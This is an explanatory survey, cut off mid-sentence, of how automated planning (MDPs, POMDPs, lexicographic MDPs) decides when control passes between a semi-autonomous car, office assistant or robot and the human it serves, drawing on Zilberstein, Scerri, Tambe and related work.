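# Planning the transfer of control between an automated vehicle and its driver

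## Semi-autonomous systems and the planning tools behind them

A semi-autonomous system is a machine that can act alone under some conditions but may need a person to reach its goal. One example is a car that can drive itself only on main roads for which it has a detailed map. Suppose the fastest route to the driver's village follows such a road until near the end, where it narrows into a back road the car can't drive. The driver will have to take over there, but has had nothing to do for half an hour and is reading.

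Transfer of control is the usual name for the whole process by which responsibility for acting passes between machine and person, in either direction. For example, a driver who is reading may have to put the book down, look around and take the wheel before the road narrows. Automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance what a machine should do, can be used to decide when the transfer starts, where on the route it happens, and what the car does if the driver doesn't respond.

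In 2023, a reporter sat at the wheel of a Mercedes-Benz EQS on Interstate 10 in Southern California and leafed through the *Los Angeles Times* while the car steered and braked. Then red lights flashed, a beeping grew louder and the seat belt tugged at the reporter. This was a takeover request, the car's signal that the driver must resume driving. The reporter had ten seconds to do so before the car would alert the authorities, according to ABC News' *What it's like to experience Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot automated system*.

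### Why asking when needed is not enough

*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) explains why a planner can't simply let the car drive to the limit of its abilities and then request help. People take time to switch between activities, and how much depends on what they were doing and how tired they are. They also have to look before they can act sensibly. The paper cites research in which drivers who had not scanned across a curve about five to eight seconds before reaching it failed to slow down enough. So a driver who is given control three seconds before a bend may grab the wheel at once and still take the bend too fast.

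The driver may also fail to respond, or may respond and do the wrong thing. During this time the car keeps moving towards the end of the road it can drive itself, covering about 280 metres in ten seconds at 100 km/h. The deadline for a handover comes before that point, because the car needs somewhere to stop if the attempt fails. If the last lay-by is two kilometres before the road narrows, the car has to request the handover early enough that it can still pull in there after a failed attempt.

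Where the handover happens matters as much as when. Zilberstein warns against handing over in fairly dense traffic or near hidden hazards, such as a crossing where a pedestrian may suddenly appear. A very early request avoids most of these problems, but there is little point in having the automation if the driver has to drive stretches of road the car could have managed. The National Science Foundation (2014), in its summary of the $1.2 million project that supported Zilberstein's paper, added that the person may misread the plan or not follow it. All of these concerns bear on the choice of route, so a last-minute alarm is too late to address them.

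### Live states, dead ends and strong systems

Most of the vocabulary comes from Zilberstein's paper. He argues that many machines people call autonomous are semi-autonomous, because a person occasionally has to help them. The person may perceive the situation better, be able to do things the machine can't, such as climb stairs, or do the same task more competently.

He then divides these systems by whether their planning takes the person into account. A type I system plans as if it were the only actor. His examples are the Roomba vacuum cleaner and NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars. The Roomba may have no way to represent somebody carrying it to another floor, so its plans never include that. When Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode, reports to Earth and waits for engineers to make a new plan. Its own planning model doesn't include these engineers, even though they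 are very important to the mission.

A type II system includes human actions, and the uncertainty about them, in its model. A Roomba, for example, could simply text its owner to ask to be moved to floor 2, then wait. The car in the example must be type II to choose a route that takes the driver into account.

A system has reached a *dead end* when it can no longer reach its goal, even with human help. Otherwise it is in a *live state*. A rover in safe mode with a charged battery and a working radio is live, although it is getting nowhere. A rover with a flat battery that it can't recharge is at a dead end. By the same definition a car standing in a lay-by with its driver asleep is live, since the driver can wake up and drive home, and a car wrecked on the back road is not. (The term later narrowed to states in which whoever holds control is able to act, in the formal model of 2016 by Wray,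 Pineda and Zilberstein, in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*.)

A type I system can't guarantee by its own reasoning that it will stay live, because whether a state is live depends on help that the system doesn't model. Its designer may be able to show from outside the system that it will. Zilberstein calls a type II semi-autonomous system *strong* if it always maintains a safe state, given a model of human action in which people do eventually act, and *weak* otherwise. Much of the later work tries to prove that a system is strong.

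Whether a system is strong depends on the model used. A car that issues its request ten seconds before the end of the mapped road, and has no other plan, is strong if the model has every driver responding within eight seconds. The same car with the same software is weak if the model lets a driver take thirty. A proof of strength is therefore partly a claim about drivers, and Zilberstein acknowledges that such claims are shaky. No complete operational model of human cognition exists, so planners have to build theirs largely from experience, and people's competence shifts as they learn.

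The other condition, that the human acts *eventually*, puts no limit on how long that takes. A rover can sit still until the human acts, but a car at speed needs some way to stop before it can wait. Zilberstein mentions two devices that would help, which are overriding human actions that lead to dead ends and using idle actions to give a person more time to step in. Pulling over is the natural idle action for a car. If the driver has had a stroke and will never respond, the condition is not met and the definition provides no guarantee, though the car should still stop.

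Zilberstein proposes building a strong system by ranking two objectives. The planner first ensures that the system stays in live states and only then minimises the cost of reaching the goal. He hypothesises that a fairly small partial plan can often cover every situation that matters for safety, even if it doesn't yet cover the whole way to the destination. He offers no experiment to test this, but proposes it as a research programme that would use the planning models described below.

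### Planning by expected cost

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends, with known probabilities, on the current state and action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) define an MDP in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* as having a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. In the driving example, a state records where the car is and who is driving, an action might be "carry on" or "issue a takeover request", and the transition function gives the probability that the driver responds.

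What happens next depends only on the present state. In practice, this assumption mostly means that the modeller has to include any history that matters in the state, such as how long ago the car first sounded a chime.

The planner outputs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. It covers states such as "driver silent, lay-by ahead", whereas an ordinary plan such as "sound the chime at kilometre 40, then let the driver take the back road" is no use if the driver doesn't look up.

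A journey has a destination, and nobody knows beforehand how many steps it will take. The version of the MDP that fits this is the *stochastic shortest path problem*, in which the planner seeks the lowest expected cost of reaching a goal; for the car, that could be the expected number of minutes to the village. If $C(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $s$, the best achievable expected cost $V(s)$ satisfies

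$$V(s)=\min_{a}\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big],$$

with $V=0$ at the goal. In words: pay for the next step, add the average cost of wherever that step may lead, and choose the action with the smallest total.

Here is the calculation with invented numbers. A short route takes 20 minutes if the driver takes over when asked. If the driver doesn't, the car pulls over and waits an average of 15 more minutes for the driver to respond. A longer route takes 25 minutes and stays on main roads, where the car needs no help. An attentive driver takes over at the first request with probability 0.9, so the short route takes 20 + 0.1 × 15 = 21.5 minutes on average, and the planner should choose it. For a distracted driver the probability is only 0.5, so the short route takes 20 + 0.5 × 15 = 27.5 minutes on average, and the planner should choose the longer one.

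The equation requires that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and that any policy that fails to do so has infinite expected cost. Zilberstein's assumption that people eventually act secures the first condition when the only road home needs a human driver. If the driver on the short route has any chance of never responding, whether one per cent or one in a million, that route's expected cost is infinite. With such dead ends, expected cost no longer distinguishes a slightly risky route from a terrible one. This is a good reason to treat staying live as a separate objective, as Zilberstein proposes, instead of relying on a sum of minutes to ensure it.

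### When the driver's state is hidden

The example assumes that the driver's distraction is observed directly, but in practice the planner must infer it from a camera or some other sensor in the cabin, which can be wrong. A *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. It adds a set of observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$ for the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. For the car, "the driver is distracted" is part of the hidden state and "the camera reads *distracted*" is an observation.

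Since the planner can't act on the true state, it acts on a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. After each action and observation it works out a new belief $b'$ from the old belief $b$. The rule, which Kaelbling and colleagues derive from basic probability theory, is

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The sum accounts for how the state may have changed since the last step. The factor in front of it weights each possible state by how well it fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

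Suppose the planner starts with a probability of 0.5 that the driver is distracted, the sensor is right 80% of the time whichever state the driver is in, and the driver's state doesn't change in the meantime. The sensor then reads "distracted". The probability that the driver is distracted and the sensor is right is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability that the driver is attentive and the sensor is wrong is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The updated probability that the driver is distracted is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A second, independent "distracted" reading would raise it to about 0.94, while an "attentive" reading instead would return it to 0.5.

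(The answer matches the sensor's accuracy only because the prior was even. Had the planner started from a belief of 0.1, the same reading would have brought it to just 0.31, since most "distracted" readings would then come from attentive drivers.)

The sum over old states has no effect in that example. Kaelbling and colleagues give one where it matters, with a robot in a row of four squares. The robot can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look alike, and it starts with a belief of one third for each. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. If the robot moves east and doesn't see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. After another such move, it becomes 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot has seen only identical squares,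 yet it is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, because from most other places it would probably have reached the goal or still be on its way there. A planner can reason in the same way about a driver who tends to drift from alert to tired, even between sensor readings.

At the fork, the choice of route depends on the belief $b$, the probability that the driver is distracted. If the driver's state lasts until the request, the short route takes $21.5+6b$ minutes on average. When $b$ is 1/2, that is 24.5 minutes, less than the 25 minutes the long route takes. A single "distracted" reading from the fallible sensor raises the average to 26.3 minutes, which makes the long route faster.

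Kaelbling and colleagues say that planning only for the likelier state isn't sufficient in general, and the fork shows why. At a belief of 0.55 that the driver is distracted, a planner that assumed distraction would take the long way, although the short way is still slightly quicker on average (24.8 minutes). They also point out that a POMDP doesn't distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. A chime, for example, may bring the driver's attention back to the road, and whether the driver looks up is evidence about how distracted they were.

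Planning over beliefs takes more computation. Even with only two possible driver states, the belief that the driver is in one of them can take any value between 0 and 1, and a policy has to cover every value that can arise.

### Neighbouring ideas, and the levels of driving automation

Two other kinds of shared control resemble semi-autonomous driving but pose different planning problems. Accident-prevention systems watch a human driver and step in when something is about to go wrong, such as the car drifting out of its lane. Zilberstein sets them aside because they take control only for a moment and in exceptional danger, whereas he is concerned with cars in which control changes hands as a normal part of the trip. In *mixed-initiative planning*, people help to write the plan. Zilberstein's example is MAPGEN, a system for planning the activities of Mars rovers. Such collaboration is useful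 when the software has only a partial model of the world and people have to weigh the candidate plans. In a semi-autonomous car, the person is needed to carry out the plan, at a particular place and within a particular number of seconds.

The car industry uses the six levels, 0 to 5, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The taxonomy leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance because they act only momentarily, which is much the same reason Zilberstein gives. At Level 2, the driver must supervise the car constantly and take over immediately whenever necessary. At Level 3, the driver may stop supervising but must be ready to respond to a takeover request. At Level 4, the person at the wheel need not respond, because the car can bring itself to a stable stop if nobody takes over.

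The driver with the book needs at least Level 3. In Zilberstein's terms, Levels 3 and 4 rest on different assumptions about people. A Level 3 car may be able to stop itself safely in some places, such as where there is a clear shoulder, but the standard doesn't require it to do so everywhere, so its safety can depend on a driver who responds in time. A Level 4 car has to cope with a driver who is asleep. Zilberstein's idea of overriding the human also applies differently to the two levels, since a Level 3 system disengages as soon as the driver wants it to, while a Level 4 system may delay.

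Level 3 cars are scarce in 2026 and getting scarcer. BMW is discontinuing its system in this year's facelift of the 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz is likely to drop Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class and EQS, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). It attributes the decline to high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and the narrow conditions in which the systems worked. Until recently they drove only at up to 60 km/h, in good weather, on approved German motorways, and they regularly deactivated and returned control to the driver. Mercedes' technology chief, Jörg Burzer, now wants to improve Level 2 systems first and then jump to Level 4 some time after 2030, according to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*.

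Skipping Level 3 wouldn't remove the need to transfer control. One of SAE International's examples of Level 4 is a system that drives only on motorways. When the motorway ends, somebody has to drive the rest of the way, and if that person is asleep, the car stops safely before reaching its destination.

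## Office assistants and robots that decide when to ask a person

Researchers planned handovers for office software before they planned them for cars. In the early 2000s the subject was called *adjustable autonomy*, meaning that a machine varies how much it decides for itself and passes some decisions to someone else, usually its user. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe studied it in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), with software they used every day.

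Their system, Electric Elves, ran at the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California. Each member of a research group had a software assistant named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday moved meetings when its user was running late, ordered lunch, and bid in auctions to decide who would give the next research talk. It tracked its user with a GPS receiver and could reach them by Palm VII handheld computer, mobile phone or a dialog box on their workstation. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The assistants ran day and night and monitored nearly 700 meetings.

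Friday's most frequent and hardest decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, while Friday had only clues such as the user's location. But if Friday asked and got no reply, everybody else waited in the meeting room.

### Fifty delays of five minutes

The first version of Friday learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen attributes of the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. C4.5, a standard learning program, turned the answers into two decision trees, one for what to do and one for whether to ask.

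When the second tree's output was to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues arrived at meetings and wasted their time because no word came. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on the first tree. This worked better, but once the system ran around the clock it made some dramatic mistakes. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Pynadath's cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Tambe's also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

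The last of these is the most instructive because Friday was applying a learned rule correctly. Any one of the delays might have been reasonable, but the rule ignored the nuisance to the other participants, and the system did not plan far enough ahead to choose one long delay over dozens of short ones, which would have been better. The cancelled research meeting shows a different fault. A fixed time limit forces a decision however serious a mistake would be, and it did so here even though Friday could have postponed the meeting to give its user longer to answer.

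Scerri and colleagues concede that the trees might eventually have learned to handle all of this, but only from a very large amount of data. They instead wrote the costs explicitly and had Friday plan.

### Planning who decides, and for how long

Friday plans a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a sequence fixed in advance that gives the decision to one party, takes it back if no answer comes, and may include changes that allow more time for the decision. In this notation, $H$ means giving the decision to the human, $A$ means having the agent (here, Friday) decide, and $D$ means changing the timetable, such as by postponing the meeting. Under the old rule, $H(5)A$, Friday asks the user, waits up to five minutes and then decides alone. Under $HDHA$, Friday would ask, postpone the meeting, give the user more time to answer and only then decide alone. Friday stops as soon as whoever has control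 makes the decision, so it may never reach the later steps.

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each. Three functions go into it:

- $EQ_x(t)$ is the expected quality of a decision that party $x$ makes at time $t$. It multiplies the worth of each possible outcome by its probability, so a small chance of a very costly mistake lowers it a good deal.
- $P(t)$ describes when an answer is likely to come. The chance of an answer by time $t$ is the area under this curve from 0 to $t$.
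- $W(t)$ is the cost of having left the decision open until $t$, such as the time of the people in the meeting room.

For a strategy $s$, with $c$ standing for whoever has control at time $t$, the formula is

$$EU_s=\int_0^\infty P(t)\,\big[EQ_c(t)-W(t)\big]\,dt.$$

It averages the quality of the decision, less the cost of waiting for it, over all the times at which the decision might come. For "ask, wait until time $T$, then decide alone" it splits in two:

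$$EU_{HA}=\int_0^{T}P(t)\,\big[EQ_H(t)-W(t)\big]\,dt+\Pr(\text{no answer by }T)\,\big[EQ_A(T)-W(T)\big].$$

The first part covers the cases in which the user answers in time, and the second covers silence.

In an example with invented numbers, the user's decision is worth 10 points and Friday's is worth 4. The user answers after five minutes with probability 0.5, after ten minutes with probability 0.25, and after an hour with probability 0.25. Waiting five minutes for a decision subtracts 1 point, waiting ten minutes subtracts 3, and waiting an hour subtracts 30, because by then several people have lost their afternoon.

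| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 4 | 4.00 |
| Ask and wait as long as it takes | 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × (−20) | 1.25 |
| Ask, wait 5 minutes, then decide alone | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 | 6.00 |
| Ask, wait 10 minutes, then decide alone | 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 1 | 6.50 |

Asking a person while keeping the option to take the decision back works better than deciding alone or handing the decision over once with no way to reclaim it. For the office assistant Friday, asking the user is worthwhile only because Friday can stop waiting before the hour when delay would do serious harm.

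Now suppose Friday postpones the meeting by an hour if the user hasn't answered within ten minutes. Postponing loses 5 points, but further waiting loses none. The user's answer then arrives in time, so the last case is worth 10 − 3 − 5 = 2 points instead of 1, and the total rises to 6.75. If postponing loses 8 points, Friday should decide alone. Scerri and colleagues similarly contrast a small informal meeting, which is easy to move, with a full lecture room at 5 pm on a Friday.

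When should Friday give up waiting? Suppose the user is equally likely to answer in any minute, at rate $\rho$, and that neither party's decision gets better or worse with time. Differentiating $EU_{HA}$ with respect to $T$ then gives a simple condition for the best moment:

$$W'(T)=\rho\,(EQ_H-EQ_A).$$

Friday should keep waiting as long as the loss from another minute of delay is less than the chance of an answer in that minute times the improvement an answer would bring. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at a workstation and about an hour on the handheld. With the example's 6-point difference in quality, Friday should wait for a user at a workstation until the loss from delay reaches 1.2 points per minute, but for a user on the handheld only until it reaches 0.1.

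The condition also determines when a one-off handover is enough. If every minute of waiting does the same harm, the comparison comes out the same way at every moment, so Friday should either decide at once or wait for the user however long it takes. Taking control back is worthwhile when each further minute of waiting does more harm than the last, or when the user becomes less likely to answer as time passes. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that no strategy is best in all situations, and that any given number of timetable changes is optimal in some situation.

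### From strategies to a policy

The formula gives the value of a fixed sequence for a user who stays in one place. But people leave their offices, which changes their chance of answering, so Friday needs a policy. Scerri and colleagues compute one with an MDP. Friday is a type II system because its planning model includes the user's possible answers.

Each state of the MDP includes the time relative to the meeting, the user's location, any answer from the user, who has control, the original schedule and the state of the meeting. Each meeting has 2,800 states, largely because the model divides time finely. In each state Friday can ask the user, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce that the user will or won't attend. Like the formula, the reward function adds value for a good decision and a successful meeting, and subtracts it for keeping people waiting, moving the meeting and interrupting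 the user. A fourth delay carries an infinite penalty, so Friday can't repeat the almost 50 delays.

In one resulting policy, Friday asks the user first. If the user doesn't answer, Friday waits, and if the user's situation then changes in a certain way, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without asking again. The policy contains many strategies, and the user's movements determine which one Friday follows.

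Users also wanted some control over what their Fridays did. Some forbade their Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others forbade it to act alone at certain moments, such as when they were in their offices as a meeting began. The planner puts these prohibitions first, then any states or actions that the user requires, and then expected utility, so no amount of saved time can outweigh a prohibition. Zilberstein later proposed a similar ranking for staying in live states. In a test version, ten constraints collected from all the users eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28 per cent.

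### How well it worked

After the method changed, none of the four kinds of mistake happened again. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made half or more of those delays on its own, so both Friday and the users were exercising control.

This is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison within one research group, whose members included the people who built the system. Users also felt that they had less privacy with their location on a web page, and some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their Friday classed them as late and moved the meeting. *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective, discusses privacy and social norms in the office as lessons of the project.

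A more direct test compares the policy with the formula. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the formula gives 14.8 for deciding alone, 41.9 for asking and then deciding, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. If the user is away from the department, waiting indefinitely scores about −60 million, largely because the formula assumes that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so the figure should not be read as an estimate of lost time. In six such cases the MDP's strategies matched the formula's ranking almost exactly, apart from initial delays. This is a substantial exception, since four of the six strategies began with two delays before Friday asked anything. Scerri and colleagues explain that the delays let the MDP reduce its uncertainty, a benefit the simpler formula doesn't capture.

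The formula was good enough to replace the MDP in the auctions for research talks, where circumstances varied little from week to week. Five of the seven auctions ended without human intervention. In three auctions replayed from the logs, a three-line program for "wait for the team leader, then decide alone" would have closed with 26, 20 and 23 per cent of the available time left, close to the full planner's 25, 14 and 29 per cent.

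To test whether these findings applied beyond their office, Scerri and colleagues also generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. The best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70 per cent of cases. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most competent party and leave it with them. When waiting did great harm, it was usually best to give that party a brief chance to decide and then take control back. Longer sequences of transfers were useful when the harm from waiting was between these extremes.

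A similar pattern appeared when they varied the penalty for moving a meeting. Friday asked most often when the penalty was intermediate, because it can order a delay without asking if the penalty is very small and rule one out without asking if the penalty is prohibitively large. A planner that asks less as the stakes rise may therefore be working as intended, even though it can look faulty.

### When the person and the machine disagree

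Friday's planner treats a user's answer as correct. If the user asks for a 15-minute delay, the MDP models the user as arriving 15 minutes later. This simplification is reasonable when people report their own plans, but much less safe in an emergency.

In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) point to simulations of disaster response in which human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse. The human may have a better view of the whole disaster but lack timely, accurate information about what each agent faces. For example, a commander might send a fire engine north because the largest fire is there, when the agent on the engine has just found the road blocked. If the agent obeys, the engine gets stuck. But if agents ignore the commander whenever they disagree, the team loses the guidance of the only party who can see all the fires. Schurr and colleagues conclude that a team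 cannot blindly accept or reject human input, and they say that earlier work on adjustable autonomy failed to address this problem where time is short.

Their remedy, Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time (RIAACT), is a planner that treats settling a disagreement as an action that takes time and may not be worth taking. It also treats time as continuous, whereas Friday's planner divided it into many small steps.

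A fixed rule about who wins an argument can't separate disagreements that should be discussed from those where the delay would do more harm than good. Suppose, for illustration, that when the two disagree, the human is right 70 per cent of the time and the agent 30 per cent, and that a short exchange between them raises the chance of a correct decision to 90 per cent. If a correct decision earns 10 points, the exchange adds an average of 2 points compared with simply following the human. The agent should discuss the disagreement if the delay would lose fewer points than that. With the fire about to reach a gas tank, the delay may lose far more, and the agent should follow the human straight away.

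### Attention that takes time to build

A user can answer Friday's question with one click. Taking the controls of a robot requires more preparation, because the operator may be watching other robots and first has to find out what this one is doing. Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues build this preparation into the plan with a model they call a Mixed MDP, described in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (2010).

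The Mixed MDP combines two ordinary MDPs for the same task, one with the robot's actions and one with the human supervisor's. Driving the robot by hand throughout would take a lot of the supervisor's effort, but a robot left alone could fail where its abilities are limited. The combined model adds the supervisor's level of attention, from 0 to $n$, to the state. A level might represent how often the supervisor checks on the robot. Attention can rise by only one level at a time, and the supervisor can take control only at level $n$, but control can return to the robot at any time.

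Every action in the plan has two parts. The first is what the robot or the supervisor does next, such as moving one square east. The second is a request about attention: raise it, lower it or leave it as it is. (When the supervisor is in control, the plan can also name the lower level to which attention should drop.) The supervisor may refuse a request or be too busy to meet it, so the model gives each change of level a probability. The reward for being in state $s$ at attention level $i$, when action $x$ comes with attention request $y$, is

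$$R(s)-\text{Cost}(x,y,i).$$

This formula penalizes use of the supervisor's attention even while the robot is driving itself. It therefore favors plans in which the supervisor doesn't have to watch throughout but is asked early enough before a difficult stretch.

How early the robot should start asking depends on how reliably the supervisor responds. Suppose the supervisor must move up three levels to be ready, the robot makes one request per move, and each request has a 0.8 probability of raising the supervisor one level. If the first request comes three moves before the difficult area, the supervisor is ready on arrival with probability 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. If it comes five moves before, the probability is about 94 per cent. Asking earlier takes up more of the supervisor's attention, perhaps unnecessarily, and the planner weighs that against arriving without help.

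Mouaddib and colleagues write that earlier work, including that of Scerri and colleagues, concentrated on when to transfer control, while their own plan also gives the best action for whoever has control. The supervisor is free to do something else and then return control, and the robot can resume at once because the plan covers whatever state it is in.

In a small test, the robot had to cross a seven-by-seven grid and take pictures at three of the squares. Some areas were too messy for it to navigate easily alone. It could ask for attention over Wi-Fi, and a human operator could agree or ignore the request. Mouaddib and colleagues report that a real Koala robot moved autonomously in the free areas and asked for help in the messy ones. They do not give completion times or the number of requests, and they do not compare the robot with one that simply asks on reaching a messy area. The trial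 therefore shows that the plan can run on a machine, but not how much the levels of attention help.

### What changes in a moving car

Mouaddib and colleagues name vehicles in heavy traffic as a use for their model, and a driver reading a book resembles the supervisor in it. But a robot that gets no answer to its requests can wait at the edge of a cluttered area, which a car at speed can't do.

The car also lacks the last step of Friday's strategy. Friday can always make the decision itself, though less well, but the car cannot do this on the narrow back road. If it asks and then has to act alone, it must end with a safe stop. Waiting also affects the car differently, since the harm from waiting may be close to nothing for several kilometres and then jump at the last lay-by. Slowing down gives the driver some more time to respond, as postponing a meeting does for Friday's user, but in traffic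 it creates new dangers.

Once a user has told Friday that they will be late, the decision is made, but a driver who takes the wheel has to keep driving well for as long as the car can't drive itself. The planner therefore needs to keep track of who is driving and how the driver is doing, which a model of a single decision leaves out.

Scerri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: their work plans for one decision in isolation, although each question put to a user makes a prompt answer to the others less likely. The same problem arises on a long drive when the car needs its driver four times. A route with fewer handovers may be slower but leave the driver fresher for each one, and a planner can account for this only if it plans the whole journey together.

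## Plans that weigh travel time, driver fatigue and human effort

A driver heading home wants to arrive soon and avoid driving while tired. These aims can conflict, because the car can drive itself only on main roads and the back roads may be quicker. A planner that minimises a single number must weight one aim against the other, for example by counting each minute of tired driving as three ordinary minutes. A designer would probably struggle to justify any particular weighting.

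*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) ranks the objectives instead. Its model is called a lexicographic MDP, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. If travel time ranked strictly above fatigue, fatigue would affect the choice only between routes that took exactly the same time, which hardly ever happens. Wray and colleagues therefore add *slack*, written $\delta$, the amount by which a higher-ranked objective may fall short of its best value to improve a lower-ranked one. With ten seconds of slack on travel time, the car can take a main road that is eight seconds slower than the fastest route to spare a tired driver, but not one that is a minute slower.

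### A driver who tires along the way

In the driving version of the model, the planner makes a decision at every intersection. The state consists of the previous intersection (which shows which way the car is heading), the current one, whether the driver is attentive or tired, and whether the driver or the car is driving. Each action is a choice of the next road and who will drive on it. The car can drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour.

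At each step an attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1, and a tired driver stays tired. After ten intersections, the probability that the driver is tired is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This model of fatigue is crude because the driver tires just as fast when the car is driving, and half an hour on a motorway without junctions counts as a single step.

The time cost of a road is the number of seconds it takes, plus five for traffic lights, turning and other delays. The fatigue cost is proportional to the time on the road if a tired driver is driving, and is otherwise a tiny constant. Without that constant, the car could drive a tired driver around the main roads forever with no fatigue cost. Suppose a tired driver can take a back road in 40 seconds or let the car take a main road in 60. At one unit per second, the back road has a time cost of 45 and a fatigue cost of 40,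 while the main road has a time cost of 65 and almost no fatigue cost.

While the driver is attentive, the planner puts minimising travel time first, but accepts up to ten extra seconds to favour roads the car can drive itself. Once the driver is tired, it puts minimising fatigue first. The travel times it compares for an attentive driver already include any detour the car would make if the driver became tired on the way.

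A ranking of objectives that changes with the state can produce policies that no fixed set of weights can. Wray and colleagues prove this with a four-state example in which the right policy is to stay put in every state. A weighted sum gives that policy in two of the states only if the first objective has a weight of exactly 1/3, and in the other two only if it has a weight of exactly 2/3, so no single set of weights works. More recently, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identified a general condition under which no single reward can represent the preferences in an MDP and the planner needs two.

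### Discarding actions that lose too much time

The planning algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, takes one objective at a time. Suppose time ranks first. The planner begins by ignoring fatigue and working out $Q_1(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the fastest plan from then on. Values here are costs with a minus sign, so higher is better. In each state it then keeps only the actions in the set

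$$A_2(s)=\Big\{a:\ \max_{a'}Q_1(s,a')-Q_1(s,a)\le\eta\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is the *local slack*, the loss the planner tolerates at a single step. Finally, it plans for fatigue using only the actions that remain.

The local slack has to be smaller than $\delta$, since a plan that gives up a little time at every intersection may give up a lot in total. The size follows from discounting, which means that a cost $t$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its full amount, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If every decision loses as much as the rule permits, the total loss is

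$$\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^2\eta+\dots=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Setting $\eta=(1-\gamma)\delta$ makes this total equal to $\delta$, so the plan stays within the slack even in the worst case. With $\gamma=0.9$ and ten seconds of slack, the planner is allowed to lose up to one second at each intersection.

However, the guarantee is for discounted seconds. A car that loses one second at each of 100 intersections arrives 100 seconds late, even though the discounted loss is still under ten seconds.

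The rule can also be too strict. A single detour that adds four seconds is well within a slack of ten, but the planner discards it because it loses more than one second at one intersection. Wray and colleagues say that a designer can relax the bound in practice. But the rule applies to each intersection separately, so if it allows a loss of four seconds at any of them, five such detours add 20 seconds (about 16 after discounting, if they come one after another from the start).

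According to Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), a plan found by local pruning can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan that the total slack permits. They avoid this by applying the slack to the whole journey. The planner first finds the lowest expected time, $V^*$, and then minimises the next cost over all plans with an expected time of at most $V^*+\delta$.

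The best plan of this kind may include random choices. In an example from Miura and colleagues, adapted here to roads, a quick road takes 0 units of time and causes 1 unit of fatigue, an easy road takes 1 unit of time and causes no fatigue, and the slack is 0.3. A planner that must always make the same choice has to take the quick road, so fatigue is 1. A planner that can choose at random can take the easy road with probability 0.3, which uses up the slack and lowers the expected fatigue to 0.7. The slack then limits only the average delay, and any trip on the easy road is delayed by 1, more than three times the slack.

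Solving for the whole journey takes more computation, but Miura and colleagues reduce it by examining only states that a good plan might reach. In one test, they planned a hybrid car's route and its use of the petrol engine on a map of Amherst and Northampton in Massachusetts, with travel time as the top priority. Their search generated about 2,600 states and took 67 seconds, compared with 195 seconds to process all 34,777 states.

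### When the car can't be sure the driver is tired

The model so far assumes that the car can always detect whether its driver is tired. In Wray and Zilberstein's *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015), the car cannot observe the driver's state directly and relies on a sensor that is right 75 per cent of the time.

Travel time now always ranks first, because letting the ranking vary with the car's estimate of the driver's state would have complicated the algorithm. The second penalty also now covers both manual driving by a tired driver and any manual driving on a road the car could handle.

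To keep the computation manageable, the planner calculates values only for a sample of beliefs. This introduces an error, which Wray and Zilberstein subtract from the local slack:

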